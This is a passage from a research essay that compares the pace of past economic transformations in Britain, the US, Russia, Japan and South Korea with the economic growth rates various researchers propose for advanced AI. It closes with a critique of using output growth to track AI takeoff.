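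Even if the result is right, it counts against Olson less than it seems. The equation assumes a straight-line relationship between growth and risk, so an extra point of growth must lower the risk by as much as a lost point raises it. It could not have detected a danger that appears only at very high growth rates, which few of these countries had. There is moderately good evidence that contraction is dangerous, but the evidence that fast growth is dangerous consists mostly of selected cases.

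### British wages, 1780 to 1840

Wages offer a more direct test, because industrialization may have strained workers even where they did not rebel. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, combined output estimates by Crafts and Harley with a series of manual workers' real wages by the economic historian Charles Feinstein. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent but the real wage rose by only 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. Allen named the period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in 1845, around the time it was ending.

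| Period | Growth of output per worker per year | Growth of real wage per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Wages did worst between 1800 and 1830, when output per worker was growing only about half as fast as it did afterward. So even within Britain, speed does not predict the strain. The gap between change and adaptation predicts it better, since Allen in effect describes such a gap. New machines raised what a factory owner could earn from capital, but Britain had too little capital to use them fully. From 1800 to 1830, better technology added 0.69 percentage points a year to output per worker, while extra capital per worker added only 0.13. Because capital was scarce, the profit rate rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent by the middle of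 the nineteenth. Property owners saved and invested part of these profits, and once capital had caught up with the technology, wages rose with output.

The rival explanation for the pause in wage growth is bad luck. War with France and poor harvests made food expensive in the early nineteenth century, and tariffs on imported grain kept it expensive until 1846. Allen shows that his model can reproduce the pause without these events, and suggests that they may have been incidental. But the model is calibrated to British data, so its fit to those data doesn't rule out other explanations, and wages stagnated most completely in a period that included twelve years of war.

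Economic historians disagree about the pause itself. Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) estimated that the average working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s, after allowing for unemployment, the number of children and conditions in towns. Gregory Clark, an economic historian at the University of California, Davis, built another wage series that shows faster growth, largely because he used different prices for what workers bought. He also thinks output grew more slowly than Crafts and Harley had estimated. If he is right on both points, workers gained more than anyone else from the industrial revolution. Allen finds neither Clark's wage series nor his output series convincing.

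Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that the buying power of wages lagged behind output but finds that labor's share of national income hardly changed. Both can be true because workers don't buy the same mix of goods they make. Suppose a weaver produces twice as much cloth, and the price of cloth halves relative to bread. Her employer can pay her the same share of the cloth as before, yet her wage buys no more bread. On this reading, expensive food and housing held down the buying power of wages more than rising profits did.

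In the United States, wages did better when occupations were changing quickly than when they were changing slowly. *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen 2021) finds that average real wages in Britain and America rose between 1840 and the 1970s, then stagnated again as inequality grew. By the measures of Deming and colleagues, American occupations changed fastest between 1940 and 1970 and slowest between 1990 and 2017.

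### Heights and deaths in growing towns

Adult height reflects how well people ate and how much disease they had as children, so it can reveal hardship that wage data don't show. Native-born white American men born in 1830 grew to about 173.5 centimeters on average, and those born in 1890 to about 169. *Long-Term Trends in Health, Welfare, and Economic Growth in the United States* (1997), by Dora Costa and Richard Steckel, compares this decline with the rise in income per head. Canals and railroads spread infections between towns, and the price of meat rose relative to other goods.

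Most of the early height measurements come from army volunteers, who are not a random sample. Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz, in *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle* (2017), pointed out that countries with volunteer armies tend to show a decline in height during industrialization, while countries with conscription mostly don't. They argue that taller men tend to have better prospects in civilian life, so these men stop enlisting when civilian wages rise.

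For example, half the men in a country might be 168 centimeters tall and the other half 176, for an average of 172. If the army recruits equally from both halves, the average height in its records is also 172. If good civilian jobs draw away taller men, so that they make up only a quarter of recruits, the recorded average falls to 170, although nobody has become shorter.

Ariell Zimran tested this objection by linking recruits to census records to estimate who enlisted and correct for that selection. In *Sample-Selection Bias and Height Trends in the Nineteenth-Century United States* (2019), he still found that average height fell by about 1.6 centimeters between men born in 1832 and men born in 1860. The decline seems to be real, though the raw figures can't establish its exact size. It began half a century before the American episode. Average height recovered among men born in the early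 twentieth century and then kept rising, while Americans continued to leave farming as fast as before.

Deaths in British cities suggest a similar setback. In *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate* (1998), Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy in provincial cities of more than 100,000 people fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s, and did not clearly pass its earlier level until the 1870s. The national figure stayed close to 41 for most of that time.

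Szreter explained the pattern in *Economic Growth, Disruption, Deprivation, Disease, and Death* (1997). Cities grew faster than their sewers and water mains, partly because the ratepayers who controlled town councils didn't want to pay for them. Conditions improved after more working men got the vote and councils began borrowing to build. In this case historians can observe the gap that Huntington and Ogburn described, because they can date the sewers separately from the deaths.

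Romola Davenport, in *Urbanization and Mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (2020), questioned how much of the rise in deaths was due to city growth. She found that deaths rose mainly among children aged one to four, and in many kinds of places, including some rural ones. Scarlet fever became more deadly around the same time. If it caused much of the increase, rapid urban growth caused less of it than Szreter and Mooney thought. The change in scarlet fever doesn't explain why large cities were already much less healthy than the countryside.

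National averages also hide part of the harm done by moving to cities. If life expectancy is 30 in cities and 45 in the countryside, moving a fifth of the population to cities lowers the average by about three years, even if life expectancy stays the same in both places. So a steady national figure in those decades could mean that conditions were improving within many places while more people lived in the worst ones.

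How much public works helped is also uncertain. David Cutler and Grant Miller, in *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances* (2005), credited filtered and chlorinated water with nearly half the fall in deaths in large American cities between 1900 and 1936. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Kofi Charles and Daniel Rees rechecked the data and found a much smaller effect.

### Russian deaths in the 1990s

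Russian life expectancy fell from almost 70 years in 1989 to 64 in 1994. For men it fell from 64 to between 57 and 58. Few countries at peace have recorded a comparable fall. Middle-aged men accounted for much of the increase in deaths. They died of heart disease, alcohol poisoning, accidents, suicide and murder, and rarely of hunger.

In *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis* (2009), David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee blamed the speed of economic reform for the rise in deaths. They compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 across the post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They counted a country as a mass privatizer if it had transferred at least a quarter of its large state firms to private owners within about two years, through vouchers or giveaways to insiders. After adjusting for income, war and other differences, they estimated that mass privatization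 raised these death rates by 12.8 percent in the short term, with a 95 percent interval of about 8 to 18 percent. Using the EBRD's privatization scores instead lowered the estimate to 7.8 percent.

They proposed job loss as the mechanism. Soviet firms had also run clinics, housing and nurseries, so a man who lost his job could lose access to those too. Male unemployment rose by more than half after mass privatization. The harm did not appear in countries where more than 45 percent of people belonged to a church, union, club or similar organization.

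In a 2010 reply in *The Lancet*, John Earle and Scott Gehlbach found that the association disappeared when they corrected the dates of privatization, allowed a short delay before it could affect deaths, or let each country have its own underlying trend. They also compared Russian regions and did not find more deaths where privatization had gone further. In a separate study of thousands of firms, Earle, David Brown and Álmos Telegdy had found that privatization caused little job loss in Russia or in three other countries, which weakens the case for the proposed mechanism. Christopher Gerry, Tomasz Mickiewicz and Zlatko Nikoloski, in another 2010 reply, also reported that the result depended on how one set up the test.

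The argument over trends matters because Russian deaths were already rising before privatization began. Mikhail Gorbachev's government restricted alcohol in 1985, and male life expectancy rose sharply. *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis* (2013), by Jay Bhattacharya, Christina Gathmann and Grant Miller, found that deaths later rose most in the regions where the campaign had saved the most lives. Many of the men who died in the early 1990s may have been heavy drinkers who would have died a few years earlier without the campaign. Ignoring this would mean attributing some of the rise to whatever reform came next. Stuckler and his co-authors reasonably answered that allowing every country its own trend removes much of the effect they were trying to measure.

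King and other colleagues later compared Russian towns that each depended on one industry. In *The Effect of Rapid Privatisation on Mortality in Mono-Industrial Towns in Post-Soviet Russia* (2017), they reported that working-age men were about 13 percent more likely to die between 1992 and 2006 in towns that had privatized quickly than in those that had done so slowly. Because all the towns were in Russia, differences between countries can't explain the result. But the towns that privatized quickly may have differed in other ways, and the researchers relied on surviving relatives to report the deaths.

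Even if the 13 percent effect is accurate, it explains only part of the rise in deaths in Russia, where death rates among working-age men increased by more than half between 1990 and 1994. Other fast reformers avoided a rise on that scale. Poland freed most prices at the start of 1990, and its life expectancy was rising by 1992. The Czech Republic carried out one of the largest voucher privatizations, and life expectancy there rose throughout. Poland also roughly doubled the share of output it spent on pensions, while in Russia pensions and wages often arrived months late and inflation wiped out savings. Across these countries, the speed of legal reform is a poor predictor of deaths. The size of the fall in income and how well people were protected from it look more important, though the two effects can't be separated by comparing a dozen or so countries that differed in many respects.

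### Fast growers whose health improved

Life expectancy allows a rough comparison of all seven episodes. The British figures are historians' estimates for England. The Japanese, Soviet and Russian figures come from official life tables, and the rest are national or international estimates. All the figures are rounded, and the Soviet ones are for 1926 and 1939. Russia's growth rate comes from its national accounts.

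| Episode | Life expectancy, start and end | Change per decade, in years | Income growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 35 to 41 | +0.6 | 0.6% |
| United States | 40 to 71 | +3 | 1.5% |
| Soviet Union | 44 to 47 | +2 | 4.0% |
| Japan | 61 to 73 | +5 | 8.1% |
| South Korea | 56 to 74 | +5 | 7.4% |
| China | 66 to 75 | +3 | 5.5% |
| Russia | 70 to 66 | −4 | −5% |

The two fastest-growing countries in the table gained the most years of life per decade, and the only country whose income fell also lost years. Very rapid economic change and rapidly improving health can therefore occur together for decades, which a simple link between speed and strain would rule out. But the table doesn't show that rapid growth improves health. Japan and South Korea could catch up in health, as they did in income, by importing what other countries had already developed, including vaccines, antibiotics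 and water treatment that nobody in Britain had in 1830. Poorer countries that grew slowly also caught up somewhat in health.

Life expectancy also doesn't capture some real harm. Japanese factories poisoned the people of Minamata with mercury, and air pollution gave residents of industrial Yokkaichi asthma. Japan's suicide rate reached almost 26 per 100,000 in 1958, with young people heavily affected. But it fell to about 14 by 1967, while the economy was growing faster than ever.

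In South Korea some of the strain came a generation later. People who grew old around 2000 had raised their children expecting the children to support them. Many of those children had moved to the cities, and the national pension began in 1988, too late for their parents to build up much entitlement. Among people aged 65 and over, the suicide rate rose from about 14 per 100,000 in 1990 to about 80 in 2010, and nearly half were poor by the usual international measure. Ogburn's idea of lag fits this case well, because family customs and pensions both adapted more slowly than work. The delay harmed people who were too old to adapt themselves.

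The Soviet row is the most misleading. Its dates span the famine of 1932 and 1933, which killed between 5 and 9 million people. The Soviet Union and South Korea were the two fastest episodes on the farm and urban measures. South Koreans mostly moved because city work paid better. The Soviet state took grain from starving peasants, deported those it labeled rich, and from late 1932 used internal passports to stop others from leaving the worst-hit districts. Neither measure distinguishes people who move toward something better from people whom a government drives out.

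### Losses concentrated in a few places

National rates can also be low while some communities are devastated. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied American imports from China in *The China Syndrome* (2013). They divided the country into 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, and estimated how exposed each was between 1990 and 2007:

exposure = Σ (zone's share of national jobs in an industry × rise in Chinese imports in that industry) ÷ workers in the zone

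The sum covers every industry. If furniture imports rise by $10 billion, a zone with 5 percent of American furniture jobs is assigned $500 million of that increase. If the zone has 100,000 workers, its exposure from furniture is $5,000 per worker.

Booming American demand for a product might raise imports while also helping local workers, which would hide the damage from Chinese competition. Autor and his co-authors therefore used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the rise in imports caused by China's growing capacity. They found that each extra $1,000 of exposure per worker over a decade lowered manufacturing employment by about 0.6 percent of a zone's working-age population. Annual earnings fell by about $550 per adult, while government transfers rose by only about $58 per resident. Few people moved away. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021),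 the same economists found that employment in the exposed zones was still depressed in 2019.

The change was modest for the country as a whole. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, including Autor, Dorn and Hanson, put the loss at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, or less than 2 percent of employment. The losses came in a decade when occupational churn was unusually low. The method compares zones with one another, so it shows which zones lost relative to others but can't establish the national effect. Cheaper goods helped shoppers everywhere. Some economists think new jobs in services and exporting replaced many of the lost ones, but those jobs were mostly in other places and often went to other people.

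Concentration also helps to explain how people in Britain could suffer while the country changed so slowly. Income per head was growing by only about 1 percent a year, but G. H. Wood's estimates show the number of handloom weavers in the cotton trade falling from 240,000 in 1830 to 43,000 in 1850, as power looms spread. In 1830 these weavers made up between 3 and 4 percent of British workers.

A shrinking trade does more harm when it shrinks faster than its workers retire. The table's figures are based, as before, on the assumption that careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread. If the number of workers falls by more than retirement alone would reduce it, some have to leave in mid-career, even if no young people enter the trade.

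| Group | Period | Fall in numbers | Fall from retirement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese farm workers | 1950–1965 | about 33% | 38% |
| South Korean farm workers | 1970–1985 | about 25% | 38% |
| Soviet farm workers | 1928–1940 | about 30% | 30% |
| British handloom weavers | 1830–1850 | 82% | 50% |
| American apparel workers | 2000–2010 | about 67% | 25% |

This comparison identifies the weavers and the American apparel workers as groups under severe pressure, which no national growth rate or urban share would do. But it fails for the Soviet Union, because it can't detect force. It would also have missed the pressure on the weavers in 1830, when there were as many of them as in 1820 but their weekly pay had fallen by more than half since about 1805. Many had kept weaving at lower rates because they were too old to learn another trade or because the nearby mills preferred to hire women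 and children.

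## How historical rates compare with those proposed for AI

An economy growing by 2 percent a year, the benchmark for the technological frontier, becomes about seven times as rich in a century. Japan's income per head rose fast enough during its postwar boom to do that in about 26 years, and at South Korea's pace it would have taken about 28. Some researchers argue that AI could do it in ten years or fewer, while others expect AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth. These researchers state their claims in different units, including technological progress, productivity, world output and numbers of robots, so the claims need converting before anyone can compare them with history.

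### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They count those years from when AI contributes as much to research as people do. They think that is likely within two decades and possible within one.

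Their argument rests on a standard model of how research produces technology:

growth rate of technology = *α* × *S*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

*S* is research effort, *A* is the current level of technology and *α* is a constant. The paper sets *λ* at 0.75 because researchers duplicate one another's work. At that value, doubling their number raises progress by only 68 percent. It sets *β* at 2.4 because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With these values, research effort that grows by 4 percent a year, roughly its pace since 1930, keeps technology growing by 1.25 percent a year. The paper calls this ordinary progress, and a century of it multiplies productivity by about 3.5.

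To make technology grow ten times as fast, research effort first has to increase 21.5-fold, since 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It then has to grow by 40 percent a year because new ideas get harder to find. Over a decade, the total increase is about 600-fold. In the conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which the model converts into more than 300 years of progress.

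Research also needs laboratories, clinical trials and people to run them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, still far below the increase they expect. They add that AI could design better experiments, replace some of them with simulations and make rapid progress in fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics. The last point supports fast income growth less well than fast scientific progress. As the dispute over British cotton showed, a fast-growing sector raises overall growth only in proportion to its weight in the economy, which can shrink as its products get cheaper.

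In a footnote, they try a more pessimistic assumption, which they credit to the economist Philip Trammell. Once all the experiments that can run in parallel are running, extra researchers have to wait for those that must run in sequence. Growth then rises only with the logarithm of research effort, so a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises growth from 1.5 to 19.6 percent a year. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear. The case is weaker than the 19.6 percent figure suggests, because growth reaches that rate only at the end of the decade. If research effort rises by the same factor each year, growth averages about 10.6 percent and the decade brings about 70 years of progress, or fewer if ideas get harder to find.

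In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect people to speed up with the technology. If all the events of the century after 1925 had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have produced a different and much riskier decision. In another of their examples, the technology of the past century arrives on its actual dates, but everyone is awake for only 100 minutes a day. Institutional procedures also take time. American drug regulators must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and the meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine came almost a month after the trial results.

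Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in technology and society's adjustment to it. If technology had moved ten times as fast during the nine years that most American states took to adopt accident compensation, it would have delivered about 90 years' worth of new machinery in that time.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar but narrower claim in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He also hoped, but did not forecast, that developing countries' economies might grow by 20 percent a year, with half of that growth coming from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology.

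### What gets multiplied by ten

A tenfold speedup means very different growth rates depending on what speeds up. The rates in the table come from compounding ten years of ordinary growth into each year, and they are not forecasts.

| What speeds up | Ordinary growth per year | Growth if a century fits into a decade | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity, low estimate | 1% | 10.5% | 7.0 years |
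| Productivity, MacAskill and Moorhouse | 1.25% | 13.2% | 5.6 years |
| Frontier income per head | 2% | 21.9% | 3.5 years |
| World output | 3% | 34.4% | 2.3 years |

The growth rate in the first row looks close to rates that some countries have reached. Jordan's income per head grew by 9.1 percent a year after 1973, and Japan's grew by 8.1 percent a year during its boom. The rate in the third row is two and a half times Japan's, and the rate in the fourth is nearly four times Japan's. The phrase "a century in a decade" could reasonably be taken to mean any of the rates in the table.

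But the first two rows measure productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, while the Japanese figure measures income. Japan's income grew partly because the country built factories and put more people to work in them. Crafts estimates that its productivity grew by between 3 and 4 percent a year. The proposed 13.2 percent is three to four times as fast, so the proposal is much further from historical experience than the income figures suggest.

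Faster productivity growth should eventually raise income by more than the productivity gain, because better technology gives firms a reason to invest. In the standard growth model, if workers receive two-thirds of national income, productivity growth of 1.25 percent supports income growth of about 1.9 percent. If productivity grew ten times as fast, whether income would grow by 13 percent or by about 20 percent depends on whether firms could also build factories and equipment ten times as fast.

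### Models of explosive growth

Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times its recent rate. Ten years of 30 percent growth would multiply output nearly 14-fold, slightly more than South Korea's income grew in 35 years.

The usual argument for such rates is that AI could remove the limit that labor puts on growth. A country can accumulate machines but can't quickly add workers, so each additional machine adds less output than the one before. If AI and robots could do all the work, an economy could spend its output on more labor as well as more machines. Doubling both would double output, and better technology would raise it further.

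Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined this argument and nine objections to it, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They found explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labor, but thought high confidence in this was unwarranted. GATE, a simulation from the research institute Epoch AI, links spending on computing power to the share of tasks that AI can do, and that share to economic growth. It can also produce growth of 30 percent a year or more.

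Growth depends heavily on how much of the work AI takes over. Suppose every product needs a fixed mix of tasks, AI does its share almost for free, and the people it replaces move to the remaining tasks. If AI takes over half the hours within ten years, output per person doubles, growing about 7 percent a year, roughly South Korea's pace. If it takes over nine-tenths in the same period, output per person rises tenfold, or about 26 percent a year. In both cases growth then stops until AI takes over more. Growth above 30 percent a year for longer than a decade requires that human labor stop limiting output almost everywhere.

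The highest proposed rates are for physical production. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), which its authors call a rough research note, describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Davidson and Hadshar guess that workers would become about twice as productive, firms would be run about three times as well and the number of manual workers would double, which together would raise physical output roughly tenfold within a few years. If that took five years, output would grow by 58 percent a year. In the second, robots replace the workers, and Davidson and Hadshar argue that existing technology would let the robots and their factories double in number about once a year. The third relies on nanotechnology, machines that build at a very small scale.

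Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also estimates a doubling time of roughly a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the cognitive work people do. According to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and calculates how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if labor cost nothing. This is more careful than guessing about robots, but it assumes the hardest step, that machines can already do everything workers do.

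Rough calculations from world totals suggest that annual doubling isn't absurd, but would take an economy very unlike the present one. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) uses figures from a standard climate-economy model, in which the world had about $295 trillion of capital in 2020 and produced $135 trillion that year. If nobody consumed anything, all output went into new capital and a tenth of the old capital wore out each year, the stock would grow by about 36 percent a year and double in a little over two years. To double in one year, each dollar of capital would have to produce about 2.4 times as much as it did in 2020. Free labor might achieve some of this, since many factories stand idle at night for want of workers. An economy of robots might also not need houses and roads, which make up much of the world's capital.

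The robot industry is also starting from a small base. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that output across all kinds of robots doubles about every three years on average. The supply of one type of precision gear limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times the current rate. At the industry's average pace, humanoid production would take nearly 15 years to reach that limit, although the limit should rise as suppliers expand.

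### Proposals for slower change

Daron Acemoglu of MIT gives one of the lowest estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). His calculation multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. He estimates that AI could profitably take over or assist with 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years, at a saving of about 14 percent:

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

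AI would therefore raise productivity by about 0.66 percent over the decade, adding less than 0.07 percentage points to annual growth. Allowing for harder tasks lowers the total to 0.53 percent. If frontier growth is otherwise 2 percent a year, the doubling time drops from 35 years to 34.

Acemoglu's estimate is low because of the values he put into his equation. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used other values in the same equation in *AI and Growth* (2024) and got a central estimate of 0.68 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's. A second method, based on earlier technologies, gave them up to 1.3. Acemoglu took his savings from experiments with the AI tools of the early 2020s, and he left out any effect of AI on the pace of invention, which is MacAskill and Moorhouse's whole case. He predicts what AI of a known kind will do within ten years, while they describe what would follow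 if AI could replace researchers.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, but they give no growth rate. Factories needed about 40 years to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and reorganize work to suit the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor think that how fast people and organizations can change limits how fast AI can spread, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

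MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions adapt slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that institutions will slow the spread of technology, while MacAskill and Moorhouse infer that technology will change faster than institutions can adapt. History has examples of each. Factory owners were slow to adopt electric motors, while British cities filled up long before councils built sewers. Which pattern AI follows probably depends on whether its users need anyone's permission or cooperation, which will vary by use.

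Ye and colleagues take a middle position. In their climate-economy model, world income per head grows by 1.8 percent a year in 2100 without AI. If AI resembles earlier information technology, the rate is about 2.1 percent. If it resembles an industrial revolution, growth rises gradually to 4.1 percent by 2100. They based that figure on how much past industrial revolutions had raised growth.

| Industrial revolution | Growth before and after | Multiplied by |
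|---|---|---|
| First, productivity in England | 2% to 5% per decade | 2.5 |
| Second, world income per head | 0.54% to 1.20% per year | 2.24 |
| Third, world income per head | 1.20% to 2.50% per year | 2.08 |

The third factor is doubtful because its starting rate, 1.20 percent, is the rate that followed the second revolution, before 1914. The comparison therefore seems to skip the boom of the 1950s and 1960s, when the world economy grew faster than it has since. The other two factors are more defensible, and they show that an industrial revolution can look modest in the growth statistics of its time. Hanson, by contrast, measured a roughly 140-fold speedup because he compared the industrial era with millennia of farming. An "industrial revolution" from AI could therefore mean doubling the growth rate or multiplying it a hundredfold, depending on which periods one compares.

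Economists' forecasts are near the bottom of this range. The 1.8 percent baseline draws on surveys of experts, including some who study the economics of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked academic economists more directly in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The median economist expected American output to grow by about 2.5 percent a year, and by less than 5 percent even if AI advanced rapidly.

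AI researchers have been more open to a sudden acceleration. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked them what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance of dramatically faster technological progress within two years and an 80 percent chance within 30. Respondents also thought it about as likely as not that a feedback loop in AI research could make progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The answers had hardly changed since 2016. But the respondents know more about AI than about factories or drug trials, and the questions were about technology rather than income.

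### The proposals against Japan

The last column divides Japan's doubling time of 8.9 years by that of each proposal, so a value of 2 means output doubles twice as fast as Japan's did. It uses doubling times because growth rates exaggerate differences at high speeds. Growth of 100 percent a year is 12 times Japan's rate, but output doubles only about nine times as often.

| Proposal | Growth per year | Doubling time in years | Speed compared with Japan |
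|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, added to 2% frontier growth | 2.07% | 34 | 0.3 |
| Ye and colleagues, AI like earlier information technology | 2.1% | 33 | 0.3 |
| Aghion and Bunel, added to 2% frontier growth | 2.7% to 3.3% | 21 to 26 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Ye and colleagues, AI like an industrial revolution | 4.1% | 17 | 0.5 |
| Surveyed economists, rapid AI progress | under 5% | over 14 | under 0.6 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, century of productivity in a decade | 13.2% | 5.6 | 1.6 |
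| Amodei's hope for developing countries | 20% | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Century of frontier income growth in a decade | 21.9% | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Davidson; Erdil and Besiroglu; GATE | 30% or more | 2.6 or less | 3.4 or more |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, conservative scenario | 48% | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Davidson and Hadshar; Binder | about 100% | 1 | 8.9 |

The rows measure different quantities. Most of the high proposals are for total output, while the Japanese figure is per person. Japan's population grew by a little over 1 percent a year, so its total output doubled in about eight years. Using total output instead lowers a ratio of 8.9 to about 7.8. The last row covers physical production, which is only part of an economy.

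None of the proposals comes close to Japan's rate. One group stays below 5 percent, slower than every East Asian boom in the comparison, and the other starts at 13 percent. The main disagreement is over whether AI will replace nearly all human labor, or at least nearly all research labor. The example of automating half of all working hours suggests that if AI replaces only part, a rate like Japan's would be a natural outcome for the frontier economies, so it is odd that so few people propose one.

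### Moving workers at ten times the American pace

Farming's share of American workers fell from 41 to 3 percent in 90 years. At ten times that pace, the same fall would take nine years, or about 42 percentage points per decade. That is nearly twice the official rate for the Soviet Union and 2.6 times South Korea's. The fall from 50 to 25 percent, also at ten times the American pace, would take four and a half years, compared with the 15 it took in Japan and South Korea.

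These ratios resemble those for income, but they understate the difference for workers. Farming can shrink that far over 90 years through retirement alone, but over nine years retirement would remove fewer than a quarter of the farmers, assuming 40-year careers and a workforce of constant size. In a workforce of 100 that starts with 41 farmers, about 9 would retire and 3 farming jobs would remain, so about 29 people would have to find other work before retirement age.

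Displacement like this has happened in single trades, such as American apparel after 2000, but apparel workers made up well under 1 percent of the country's employment. In none of the market economies compared here did more than a quarter of the workforce go through anything similar within nine years. So even where AI's proposed effect on income is only two or three times Japan's, its effect on people in mid-career could be unlike anything in these cases.

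Faster growth in output doesn't have to move workers at the same speed, as Japan's boom showed. AI could also change jobs without eliminating them, or employers could be slow to replace staff. The nine-year figure illustrates a tenfold change in the mix of jobs. None of these proposals for income or technology directly predicts such a change.

### Borrowed technology and a borrowed world

The table's comparison with Japan arguably makes the gap look far too small, because Japan was catching up with the frontier. Compared with the frontier's doubling time of about 35 years, growth of 30 percent a year is 13 times as fast and annual doubling is 35 times as fast.

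*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that the historical pace of progress at the technological frontier reflects how slowly research effort grew. In one estimate it gives, research effort rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. If AI multiplies research effort by thousands, the past pace of human research no longer shows what is possible.

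That answer covers inventing technology but not putting it to use, for which Japan is better evidence. In 1950 Japan had decades of foreign inventions available that it had not yet adopted. The United States would be in a similar position if AI produced inventions faster than firms could apply them. Japan, South Korea and China all had a stock of unused technology, high investment and governments eager for growth, yet none kept income per head growing much faster than 8 percent a year for a generation. Growth well above that rate would require AI to speed up construction, training and management as well as research. Davidson and Hadshar's case for robots at least addresses this, unlike a case based on research alone.

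Japan was also a single country, while most of the high rates proposed for AI are for the whole world. A country can buy oil and machinery from abroad and sell its products to foreigners, which the world as a whole cannot do. In Christiano's list, the fastest doubling of world output took about 15 years. Growth of 30 percent a year would double output nearly six times as fast, and annual doubling would be 15 times as fast.

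World growth could lag behind growth in a few leading countries at first, then soon approach it. Suppose an economy with a quarter of world output starts growing by 30 percent a year while the rest grows by 3 percent. World growth is just under 10 percent in the first year, only a little faster than Japan's total output grew. It rises to about 17 percent after five years and about 24 percent after ten, because the fast economy has come to produce most of the world's output. National growth rates are therefore the right comparison for the first few years, and world growth rates are the right one for longer periods.

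### Whether output would show the change in time

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) makes a different criticism, that output is the wrong thing to track, and objects to two definitions that researchers often use. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had defined transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast. Christiano had defined a slow AI takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, almost four times the fastest rate the world economy has ever reached.

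Kokotajlo cares most about a "point of no return", after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster growth and a point of no return would both result from advances in AI, but possibly from different advances and after different delays. He gives several reasons why growth might come later:

- To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could still be worth the price to a political faction.
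- Companies need years to design products and build factories, while a conquest can be quick. Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico.
- Governments in a cold war might keep their best AI to themselves and sell little of it.

His historical example is European empire. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output didn't grow much faster until the nineteenth century. The example is weaker than it looks because world output doesn't show how the conquering countries were changing. Britain's population grew by about 0.4 percent a year between 1500 and 1700, nearly three times as fast as over the previous five centuries. Someone tracking the leading countries might have noticed an acceleration before 1700, though probably not before Cortés reached Mexico.

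A common reply to Kokotajlo is that AI can be useful in far more ways than it can be catastrophic, so growth should speed up somewhat before any catastrophe. He answers that noticeably faster growth might require automating something like 30 percent of human tasks, and that those tasks could already include enough to cause a disaster. He agrees that the market value of AI companies would be a better warning sign than world output, since investors can respond before output changes.

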